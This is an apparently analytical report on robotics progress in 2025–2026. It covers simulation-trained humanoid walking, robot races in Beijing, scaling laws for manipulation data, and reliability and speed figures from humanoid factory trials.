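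Gains from a better harness can come quickly because they require no new robots and little or no new robot data, but they are limited by the ability the model already has. Once the bottle task succeeds ten times out of ten, only speed and cost are left to improve. The next jump then depends on a better model, better hardware or a harder task for which the harness is still poor.

Testing what people can do with the same robot can show how much room there is for such jumps. Human operators never failed on RoboDojo's real arms, while even the best policy usually did. The arms and cameras were therefore good enough, and better control alone could close almost the whole gap. New software is much less likely to produce a sudden improvement where a skilled operator also fails, perhaps because the robot's fingers are too clumsy.

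Reliability will also take longer to demonstrate than a jump in ability. After ten successes in ten attempts, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is only 69%. Raising that limit to 99% would take 367 successes in a row. At the improved harness's speed and price, that would require about 24 hours of continuously standing bottles up and $4,700 in AI charges.

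## Humanoid walking and running

Language models respond too slowly to keep a two-legged robot upright, so a separate controller handled balance in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test. Such controllers have improved quickly. The fastest humanoid in Beijing's first robot half-marathon, in April 2025, took more than two and a half hours, and a year later the winning robot beat the human world record.

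### Learning to walk in simulation

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a good example of a modern walking policy. It is a neural network with 10 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the vision-language model inside π0. It receives the positions of the joints and the motion of the body, but no camera images, and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. A second policy, which uses cameras, sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and System 0 moves the joints toward those targets while keeping the robot balanced. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

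Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. The company took over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and converted it to the robot's joints. A simulated robot then tries to copy the recordings, and earns more reward the closer it stays to them. A common formula for this kind of reward is

r = exp(−e²/σ²),

where e is the difference between the robot's pose and the recorded one, and σ sets how strict the scoring is. A perfect match earns 1 at that instant and a large error earns almost nothing. Engineers usually end the attempt when the robot falls, so a robot that falls two seconds into a ten-second recording can earn at most a fifth of the available reward. The policy therefore learns to balance as a by-product of learning to copy, and Figure didn't need separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching.

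More than 200,000 of these simulations run in parallel. Even if each ran no faster than real time, one hour of training would give the policy nearly 23 years of practice.

Figure also varied the physics from one simulation to the next, a method called domain randomisation that typically covers friction, mass and delays. The company says this let System 0 run directly on real robots.

The method can fail when a real floor's properties are outside the simulated range. Understanding Robots reports that a robot from Fauna Robotics walked well on almost every surface but tripped on a carpet with extremely high friction, after which the company bought a lot of carpets.

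Policies don't have to copy people. Tiangong Omni, which won a 400-metre race for smaller humanoids in August 2026, ran with its arms raised near its face. According to an engineer cited in EssentiallySports' *Wild Scenes as Robot Taken Out of Competition by Stretcher* (2026), this style emerged from reinforcement learning and nobody had programmed it.

### The Beijing half-marathons

The 2025 race went badly for most entrants. Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes one robot falling at the starting line and another losing its head. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of the robots, and teams could swap in substitute robots for a time penalty. Only four robots finished within the four-hour limit, though Asia Times reports that six eventually finished.

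| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 102 |
| Finishers | 6 | 47 |
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra | Honor's Lightning |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| How the winner found its way | Followed a person wearing a signalling device | Used its own sensors |

The number of teams in 2025 comes from the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Bloomberg counted 21 robots that year. The 2026 counts come from the organisers, as reported by the Chinese newspaper 科普时报.

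The improvement in speed is real, and the 2026 course was harder, with more bends and slopes (Yang and Li, 2026, *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*). But much of the gain came from better bodies. The Associated Press reports in *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) that Honor, a smartphone maker, gave its robot legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system.

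The fastest robot, a remote-controlled Honor entry, finished in 48:19 but did not win. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised the Honor robot's time to about 58 minutes.

李 (2026) reports that the rules allowed people to help even autonomous robots in four situations. China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026) reports that the winner hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after staff adjusted it. Ara (2026) instead reports that the remote-controlled robot fell, 100 metres from the finish. Both sources call the robot Lightning, so they may be describing the same incident.

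IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that 38% of the teams, or about 39 of the 102, were autonomous. Eighteen of them finished, as did 29 of the remaining 63 or so, a rate of 46% in both groups. Removing the operator therefore didn't obviously make a robot less likely to finish, although stronger teams may have been more willing to try it.

Reliability improved much less than speed. If a breakdown is equally likely at every kilometre, the finishing rates imply that a typical robot would have covered about 18 kilometres before failing in 2025 and about 27 in 2026. That distance rose by roughly half, while the winning speed tripled. Even this gain is uncertain, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the finishing rates (12% to 54% in 2025 and 36% to 56% in 2026) overlap heavily. The 2026 race also had many new teams, and one team in 2025 never planned to run the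 whole distance.

### Records at the World Humanoid Robot Games

Robots then beat human records over shorter distances at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that 2,056 robots from 666 teams competed in 51 events. Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the first day, 8.86 on the fourth and 8.64 in the final. The table uses times from BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) and adds the April half-marathon.

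| Distance | Best robot | Men's record | Robot's average speed | Man's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon | 50:26 | 57:20 | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

The robots were as fast over 1,500 metres as over 400, whereas people are much slower over the longer distance. Motors don't tire as muscles do, so a robot can hold its speed until it overheats, its battery runs out or a part breaks.

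How much the sprint improved in a year is less certain. Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) and BGR both give the best time in 2025 as 21.50 seconds. Four days later, Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gave it as over 12 seconds. The first figure has more support and means the time fell by 60%. The second would mean it fell by less than about 30%.

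Hardware mattered too. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that Honor made its robot's legs 10 centimetres longer before the Games. A robot also jumped 2.88 metres. The human high-jump record is 2.45 metres, but the two results aren't comparable, because human high jumpers take a run-up and EssentiallySports describes the robots' event as a standing jump.

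### Stopping, falling and getting up

The robot sprinters couldn't stop after the finish. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes several of them, including the champion, crashing into a padded barrier. One caught fire, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. Hitting a wall at the champion's average speed involves as much energy as falling from nearly 7 metres.

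After its 9.39-second heat, the same model stumbled towards the sidelines and people had to get out of its way, according to Gulf News' *Usain Bolt's 100m world record beaten* (2026). In the weightlifting, a robot trying to lift 15 kilograms fell headfirst onto the judges' table.

Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that other robots collapsed when the starting pistol fired or failed on the obstacle course. A Unitree engineer blamed the obstacle failures mostly on poor balance, timing and coordination. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the organisation that built Tiangong Ultra, gave current humanoids 60 out of 100. He thinks the other 40 points depend on fine, stable control over long periods.

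The half-marathon is better evidence about uneven ground than the sprint, because 李 describes a course with slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and alternating hard and soft surfaces. It provides little evidence about stairs, because a foot that lands a few centimetres off will still land on the ground on a slope but may miss the step on a staircase.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the humanoids companies are promoting need a person to get them back up after a fall, and that their batteries last minutes, not hours. He gives no test results for either claim. Simulation can teach a robot to stand up much as it teaches walking, although a robot that has broken a joint in the fall still needs a person's help.

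The races broadly support him on endurance. The fastest half-marathon took less than an hour, and the rules allowed battery swaps. Bloomberg reported that the 2025 winner used three batteries, while Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) reported that it changed its battery three times. A robot on an eight-hour shift would use less power because it would walk rather than run, but it would still need a reliable way to recharge or change batteries.

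### Safety near people

In 2026, race organisers put the human and robot runners on parallel tracks to avoid collisions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The separation was sensible, since a large robot had lost control in 2025 and crashed into the barricade between the two groups.

A home or a shared factory floor has no such barricade, and the usual safety device doesn't suit a robot on two legs. Brooks explains that industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. This stops a robot arm, but a balancing robot may fall on whoever is nearby. His former company made upper-body humanoids whose motors acted as brakes when the power went off, so the arms sank slowly. He says nobody has yet invented an equivalent for legs.

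Making a robot lighter reduces the energy of its fall, which depends on its weight multiplied by its height. 1X's 30-kilogram NEO would hit the floor with about half the energy of the 2025 Tiangong Ultra, which was slightly taller and weighed about 55 kilograms. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it 8 times as heavy and gives its fall 16 times the energy. Brooks says that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, which would make the doubled robot 512 times as dangerous. That seems too steep, and he may have meant the cube of its height.

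Brooks is right that a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. He predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people through 2035 unless they get new kinds of mechanical systems. A better walking policy would make falls rarer, but a robot that works among people must also be able to fall or lose power without hurting them.

### Why legs have improved faster than hands

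Simulation is the main reason. A walking robot mostly touches the world through its feet, and engineers can describe a floor well enough with a few numbers, such as its friction and slope. They know the robot's body from its design files. A robot that folds laundry also has to deal with cloth, which can bend in countless ways and touches itself, the table and the fingers at once, and randomising a few values doesn't cover that variety.

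Foot contact in running is also simpler and more forgiving than hand contact in manipulation. A running foot hits the ground hard, but it has a wide area to land on and does much the same thing at every step, whereas a hand has to grip each new object differently.

A simulator can also score walking automatically at every instant, because it tracks how far the robot has moved, whether it is upright and how closely its motion matches a recording. It is much harder to write a formula that scores how well a shirt is folded, and AI judges are not yet reliable enough to use instead.

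Training data for walking is easier to get than data for manipulation, because a recording of a person walking shows most of what the robot needs to copy, and the robot can learn the forces through reinforcement learning. For manipulation, a recording of the hand doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed, and a simulator that models the object badly can't supply that information. Developers have therefore relied heavily on teleoperation to collect manipulation data.

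None of these advantages carries over to manipulation, so falling race times are a poor guide to how soon robots will do housework. Speed also has little direct value, since no warehouse would let a robot run at 25 km/h near its staff. Running fast helps sell robots for shows, but Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that true progress would mean humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories.

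The races do show that motors, joints and cooling systems can survive much greater loads than most jobs would impose. Amelia Michael, who expects better AI models to improve robots abruptly, considers the Games probably the most comprehensive test so far of what humanoid bodies can do. If she is right about the models, the robots' legs will be strong enough to take advantage of them, but their hands may not be ready. In other events at the Games, robots connected cables, made beds and sorted medicine. Another Unitree engineer told Yicai Global that problems during the competitions included interrupted movements, misidentified targets and failed grasps.

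## Whether more data makes robots predictably better

Walking policies can get years of practice in a simulator, but manipulation policies still learn mostly from recordings of people, which take time and money to collect. Many optimists think further progress is a matter of paying for more data. They believe robot performance follows a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's error and the amount of data or computation used to train it. If so, a company could estimate how much another billion dollars would improve its models, as developers of language models have done since about 2020.

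### How much data halves the error

Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law,

error = a·D^(−b),

where D is the amount of data, a is a constant and b determines how quickly extra data helps. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, and every further halving takes the same multiple again.

In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) estimated the exponent b from a review of 327 papers, using failure rates as the error. Suppose a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations fails 20% of the time. The table uses their average exponents to show how many demonstrations it would need to reach lower failure rates.

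| Tasks | b | To fail 10% of the time | To fail 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.389 | 6,000 | 370,000 |
| All results | 0.276 | 12,000 | 4.2 million |
| Not in the training data | 0.155 | 88,000 | 2.8 billion |

If data is the only thing that changes, cutting the failure rate from 20% to 2% therefore takes a very large amount of data on familiar tasks and an impractical amount on new ones. Sartor and Thompson fitted a version of the formula that also adds a constant for errors that no amount of data removes. If a gripper can't handle 5% of the objects, for example, more data will never bring the failure rate below 5%.

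These exponents are rough. Only 13% of the papers tested the effect of scale, and many of those tests had just two or three data points. The fitted curve has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through three points whether or not the power law is true. Sartor and Thompson also kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes any case in which more data made a robot worse. They estimated the gap between familiar and new tasks from 15 and 27 results, respectively. When they dropped the curves that fitted poorly, the exponent for new tasks rose to 0.215, so each halving takes 25 times the data instead of 88 times.

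Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models, whose data exponent is about 0.076. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the one for language models measures errors in predicting text and the one for robots measures failed tasks.

Robots seem to benefit more from varied training data than from a larger amount of it. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* describes a study by Fanqi Lin and colleagues with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. The exponents were between 0.446 and 0.844, so halving the error would take between two and five times as many environments or objects. The π0.5 experiment, with up to 104 locations, also suggested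 that variety helps.

### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Those studies were small. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported results from 270,000 hours of manipulation data. The data was recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and the dataset was growing by 10,000 hours a week.

The company pretrained versions of its model on subsets of different sizes, then fine-tuned each version on 16 sets of tasks. It measured how far each version's predicted next action was from the actual one in recordings left out of training. The error fell on all 16 sets as pretraining data increased, following a power law, although the company doesn't give the exponent in the text. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

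Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining raised the success rate even when the policy had only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks. The best policies had both the full pretraining and more than 550 hours of task data, and they reached 99% success in some cases.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of pretraining data and about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist AI gives success rates for three tasks:

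| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are good evidence for pretraining, because they compare versions of GEN-0 with and without it. The jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is much weaker evidence for a data scaling law. The dataset grew by a factor of about 1.9. At the exponent for familiar tasks, that growth would have cut the average failure rate from 36% to about 28%, but the rate fell to 1%. For data to explain the whole drop, b would have to be about 6, which is about fifteen times the exponent for familiar tasks.

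Most of the gain must have come from changes other than more data. Generalist AI, which calls GEN-1 a system rather than just a model, also used more computing power, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. The improvement is real, and the robot also folds a box in 12 seconds instead of 34, but nobody could have predicted these gains from the GEN-0 curve.

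GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. If Generalist didn't select that run from several, the lower limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate is about 99.8%. The company says GEN-1 didn't reach 99% on some other tasks.

For new tasks, the best evidence comes from Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026. The model receives one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, then attempts the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%.

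Generalist had pretrained GEN-1.5 for over eight months, and its prediction error was still falling. But the company changed the architecture and algorithms during that time, so the decline can't be attributed to data alone. The result on the ten tasks shows that a heavily pretrained model can learn simple tasks quickly. It doesn't provide a scaling exponent for new tasks, because the company didn't report how success varied with the amount of pretraining.

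### Figure's Index dataset

Figure ran a test that better isolates the effect of data. It pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work, and pretrains its robots on the recordings. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people had uploaded over 16 million videos, and each 1,000 hours of data contained 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments.

Figure trained four models on nested subsets of Index, the largest with eight times as much data as the smallest, and kept model size and later training the same. 腾讯科技 reports that the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Before training the largest model, Figure predicted its error from the results of the smaller ones. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error over the eightfold range.

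This forecast is impressive, but it extended only one doubling ahead. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would be more than six doublings. The company also discards videos that closely resemble ones it already has. As the collection grows, more of the new videos will probably be near-duplicates, so useful data may grow more slowly than hours of video.

### From prediction error to completed tasks

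The most regular results from both companies concern prediction error rather than task success, which is what customers pay for. A policy can predict most of a recording well because most of it is easy, such as moving an empty hand across a table. But success may depend on the half second in which the fingers close around a handle, and a lower average error doesn't guarantee improvement there.

Errors compound over a long task, so steady improvement in individual movements can look like a sudden jump in completed tasks. For a task with 20 independent steps, halving the failure rate per step from 5% to 2.5% would raise the success rate from 36% to 60%.

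Prediction error has limits even as a guide to training. Generalist compared models pretrained on eight datasets and found that their prediction errors differed by less than 5%. A mix of two kinds of data from one supplier led to a higher error than either kind alone, but did better than either on a second measure, which penalises a model for proposing actions unlike the recorded ones. Generalist says that models with this combination of scores can be better suited to reinforcement learning. It also concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, which is hard to reconcile with a formula whose only variable is volume.

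Figure reports only two chore completion rates, 56% with Index and 9% without it, and two points can't show the shape of a curve. As a rough illustration, Sartor and Thompson's exponents imply that a hundredfold increase in data would cut the failure rate from 44% to about 7% if the chores count as familiar, and to about 22% if they count as new. The trial was somewhere in between, with familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. At either rate the robot would be much better, but if it did three chores a day it would still fail at least several times a month. The exponents come mostly from small studies of robot demonstrations, so they could be badly wrong for pretraining on human video.

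### A hundredfold gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% of the computing power used to train frontier models in other fields. The estimate includes the earlier training of any language or image model inside the policy. Training specifically for robots used even less. The largest such run in a subset that Epoch examined, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, used about 10²³ arithmetic operations, one five-thousandth of the total for xAI's language model Grok 4.

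Many of the best manipulation models come from organisations that also train far larger models and could presumably have used more computing power if they had expected it to help. Epoch therefore attributes the manipulation models' lower computing power to a shortage of robot data, and perhaps to the limits of robot hardware. If the shortage eases, developers can train much larger policies with existing chips and methods. In Epoch's data, the computing power used to train leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. At that pace, they would reach the frontier level of August 2025 about three years later, well before the end of 2031.

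The gain in performance might be modest, though. Sartor and Thompson found only one paper on computing power. Its average exponent is 0.141, which means that a hundredfold increase roughly halves the failure rate. The four results for pretraining average 0.304, so the same increase would cut failures to about a quarter. Larger policies would also tend to react more slowly.

Epoch's comparison is now over a year old, and the gap has probably changed. 智东西 reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for its Helix policies. That money buys about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the total for Grok 4, if a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Figure will presumably spread this over many experiments, but it can now afford a training run on the scale of 2025's frontier models.

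Language models that control robots directly have closed the gap in training compute in a different way. Epoch counts all the compute used to train any model whose parameters affect the robot's actions, so GPT-6.2 Astra would count as a frontier-scale manipulation model when it stands bottles upright. Almost none of that compute went into learning to handle objects, which may be why such models often choose the right action but carry it out imprecisely.

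### Human recordings in place of robot data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues that human video and simulation can't fully replace robot data. A human hand can do things that a gripper can't, and simulators get contact wrong, so only some of what a model learns from either will carry over to real robots. A powerful model may also learn to tell the substitute data from the robot data and treat them as separate problems. If he is right, D in the scaling law should count hours of robot experience, and adding millions of hours of human video will improve robots much less than optimists expect.

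Research at Physical Intelligence partly answers him. Without robot pretraining, the company's model represented human and robot recordings as two separate clusters. As the robot data became larger and more varied, the clusters increasingly overlapped, and performance on tests of generalisation improved. The model needed plenty of robot data to learn to connect the two kinds of recording, so human video supplements robot data here but does not replace it.

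GEN-1 is a stronger answer, because its pretraining used no robot data. However, the recordings it used were closer to robot data than ordinary video is. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the wearable pincers that people used, which record small hand movements as well as images. The pincers are something like a robot's gripper, so the recordings avoid much of the mismatch that worries Levine.

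Figure's recordings are a harder test because they show people using their own hands. In September 2025, Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone, but navigation requires no grasping. A year later, pretraining on Index greatly improved performance on three chores that require grasping. Figure still had to fine-tune the policy on data for each chore, just as GEN-1 needed an hour of robot data per task.

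Levine's argument now looks too pessimistic about pretraining. In 2026, human recordings supplied most of the data behind some of the best results, with a small amount of robot data added at the end. Even that small amount may become unnecessary for simple tasks. Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When the robot had a dustpan instead of a brush, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company found no similar use of a dustpan in its pretraining data.

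### Touch and force

Rodney Brooks objects that dexterity depends on touch and force, which video doesn't record. For example, a camera may not show that an object is starting to slip until it is too late. In the scaling law, the missing touch data would appear as an error that remains however much video a company collects.

Some skills need less touch data than this suggests. Camera-only robots have spread peanut butter, and GEN-1.5 can open zippers, though not reliably. People who wear Generalist AI's pincers can feel resistance through them, so their recorded movements reflect touch even where no sensor measures it. Generalist says that ordinary teleoperation produces slower, less fluid data partly because the operator feels no force.

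Robots can also have their own touch sensors. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes adding force measurements to the policy's inputs, and the later Helix 02 also uses fingertip sensors. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* reports that a robot running Helix 02 pushed exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe despite varying resistance, and took a pill from an organiser while its head camera couldn't see the pill. The syringe is better evidence of touch sensing, because the robot also has palm cameras that could have seen the pill.

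These sensors don't solve the data problem. Index shows how people move, but a robot would have to learn what its fingertips should feel from a much smaller set of recordings made with suitable sensors. The large gains from human video in 2026 also came on tasks where a wide range of forces works, such as picking up toys and folding towels. Brooks's objection is therefore still a good reason to doubt that more video will produce robots that can assemble small parts or route cables inside a computer.

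Developers could test Brooks's claim about the limits of video by training pairs of policies, one with touch sensors and one without, on increasing amounts of human video. If the performance gap between them on precise tasks closed as the video increased, Brooks would be wrong. If the gap stayed the same, companies would need to collect touch data on a similar scale, which would be much slower than asking people to film their chores.

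## Humanoid robots in factory trials

Factory work requires less transfer than housework, because the same parts arrive in much the same place all day. Four deployments in 2025 and 2026 show how well humanoids can do it.

Robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, loaded sheet-metal parts onto a fixture where industrial arms welded them, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes Kuavo robots, from the Chinese company Leju, loading parts at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical. G2 robots from AgiBot, another Chinese company, move tablet computers in and out of test equipment at a Longcheer Technology factory in Nanchang. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot in Hungary and Germany in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot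 picked metal brackets out of bins and set them on trays in the order each car needed.

The AgiBot column covers a six-day public test in June 2026. A dash means that the reports give no figure.

| | BMW | ZhaoFeng | Longcheer | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Figure 02 | Kuavo | AgiBot G2 | Apollo 2 |
| Number of robots | 2 | 15 | 8 | — |
| Hours | 1,250 | 1,000 | 64 | — |
| Output | 90,000 parts | 60,000 parts | 64,828 tasks | — |
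| Success rate | Above 99% (target only) | Above 98% | 99.99% | 96% |
| Speed | 150 s per load on average; 84 s required | 35 to 40 s per part; skilled worker about 15 s | 28 s per task on average | — |
| Human help | Target of zero interventions | — | At least one intervention | — |
| Preparation | Barriers, partitions, better 5G | Retraining for oil and changing light | About 60 problems fixed | Weeks of extra training |
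| Source of the figures | Figure and BMW | Press article | AgiBot and press | Google DeepMind, through the press |

The success rates come from the companies or from articles that don't explain who counted the failures. AgiBot's rate is the easiest to check, because the company streamed its test live from a customer's production line.

### Speeds implied by the totals

BMW Group says its trial lasted ten months and Figure says eleven, while a follow-up release from BMW Group (2026) gives both numbers. Both companies say the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total more than 2,100 hours in ten months, not 1,250. Figure's timeline explains the gap, because the robots spent about four months in testing at the plant before daily work began, and 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or just under six months.

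Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the trial used two robots. *BMW brings AI humanoid robots to Leipzig factory* (2026) suggests that they took turns, with one working while the other charged.

Figure's robots loaded 72 parts an hour. Each load consists of three parts, so they averaged one load every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84 seconds. Figure published that requirement but not its robots' actual cycle time. The robots may have spent much of the shift waiting for other machines, in which case they worked faster than this average.

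A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, so it works at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots clock in for work* reports that in an earlier trial, in July 2024, a UBTECH humanoid moving materials at a Zeekr car plant reached only about 20% of human efficiency, though the job was different.

A slow robot can match a worker's output by running for longer. At 37.5 seconds per part, a Kuavo working 20 hours a day would load 1,920 parts, as many as the worker loads in eight hours. But the robots at ZhaoFeng worked far less than that. If the 1,000 hours are a total for all 15 robots, each ran for about 67 hours in a year, or roughly eight shifts. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it loaded only four parts an hour. Some robots may have arrived late in the year, but either way City News Service's phrase "routine deployment" overstates how much they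 were used.

AgiBot's speed claims are also uncertain, because reports disagree on how many robots did the work. AgiBot (2026) announced in April that its robots handled up to 310 tablets an hour at Longcheer, and The Financial Daily reports that one robot did this, matching two human stations. But if each operation took 18 to 20 seconds, one robot could have handled at most 200 tablets an hour. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa says four robots worked the shift. Each would then have handled about 78 tablets an hour, half as many as a human station.

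AgiBot reports its fastest cycle times at Joyson Electronics, where its robots do precision assembly for the car industry. It claims cycles "as fast as 12.97 seconds", with over 99% success (AgiBot, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the number of robots or hours, and the fastest cycle is a poor guide to average output over a shift.

### Failures per shift

A 98% success rate over 60,000 parts means about 1,200 failures. At ZhaoFeng, that would be slightly more than one failure per hour of runtime.

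AgiBot's robots failed far less often in June. They completed 99.99% of 64,828 tasks, according to AgiBot (2026), and failed about six. The lower limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate is about 99.98%. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes one failure, in which a robot lost communication with a test machine, two tablets ended up stacked and a person had to step in. The robot moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later.

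Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), which gives the number of robots, says they worked around the clock. Zhang reports a working day from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits the 64 hours much better. Six days is long enough to establish a low failure rate per task, but too short to show how quickly joints and cables wear out. Figure's longer trial did reveal such a weakness, as the forearm failed more often than any other part.

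Reports of AgiBot's April results are less consistent. The company's website gives a success rate of over 99%, while AAP's version of the same announcement says over 99.9%, which lowers the maximum failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without errors in the eight-hour run, while The Financial Daily gives a success rate above 99.5% for the same run.

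A robot's need for help depends on its pace as well as its success rate. This table shows how many times a person would have to intervene per robot in an eight-hour shift if the robot could not correct any of its own failures.

| Pace | Parts per shift | At 96% | At 98% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW average (72 parts an hour) | 576 | 23 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Kuavo (37.5 s per part) | 768 | 31 | 15 | 0.8 |
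| AgiBot's best cycle at Joyson (12.97 s) | 2,220 | 89 | 44 | 2.2 |

Robots that correct their own mistakes need less human help. Figure's targets depended on this because its goal was no interventions at all. At the average pace, its robots made 240 loads per ten-hour shift, so even a 99% success rate would leave two or three bad loads for them to correct. Infobae reports that Apollo 2 corrected gaps in the trays by itself, so some errors at Mercedes-Benz did not need a person to fix them.

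It is also unclear what the 96% at Mercedes-Benz measures. If it is the accuracy for individual brackets and errors are independent, a tray of ten would be entirely correct only 66% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. To reach 99.9%, the robot would have to cut its error rate to one-fortieth of its current level.

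Failure rates can fall quickly once a robot is working on a real line. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* describes a Xiaomi humanoid that fits nuts to car floor parts. In four months its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98%, so it failed about one-fifth as often. Human workers succeed about 99% of the time at this job, so requiring 99.9% is needlessly strict for some tasks. In its first test, the robot kept to the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds per part for three hours.

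### When 98% is good enough

If all 15 Kuavos work full eight-hour shifts at separate stations, together they do the work of six people. At a 98% success rate, they fail about 230 times a shift in total. If a person needs two minutes to clear each failure, one attendant is busy almost the whole shift. The robots therefore save the work of about five people, before counting the cost of buying and maintaining them.

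In this arrangement, increasing speed would save more labor than improving reliability. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would free nearly all of the attendant's time, saving almost one worker's labor. Cutting the cycle to 15 seconds would let the robots do the work of 15 people instead of six, though they would need two or three attendants to handle failures. Given these numbers, ZhaoFeng's next goal of a 15-second cycle makes sense.

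Failures waste much more time on a line where each station waits for the one before it. One of ZhaoFeng's lines has 26 to 28 stations. If a failure stops 27 stations for two minutes, it wastes 54 minutes of station time. Fifteen such failures in a shift would waste nearly 14 hours, while a single Kuavo does only about three hours' worth of human work per shift. Extra parts kept between stations would keep the line running through many short stops, but a robot slower than the line would use them up.

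Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, has the same concern. He told Zhang that one malfunction can disrupt a line with dozens of workers, and that the main unsolved problem is matching human pace while staying very reliable. His view carries some weight because he is AgiBot's customer, although he has also promoted the project.

### Preparing the factory

BMW chose its body shop for the trial because the area was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. Transport robots already bring nearly all the material to the line. BMW added barriers and partitions and improved 5G coverage in the hall, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*.

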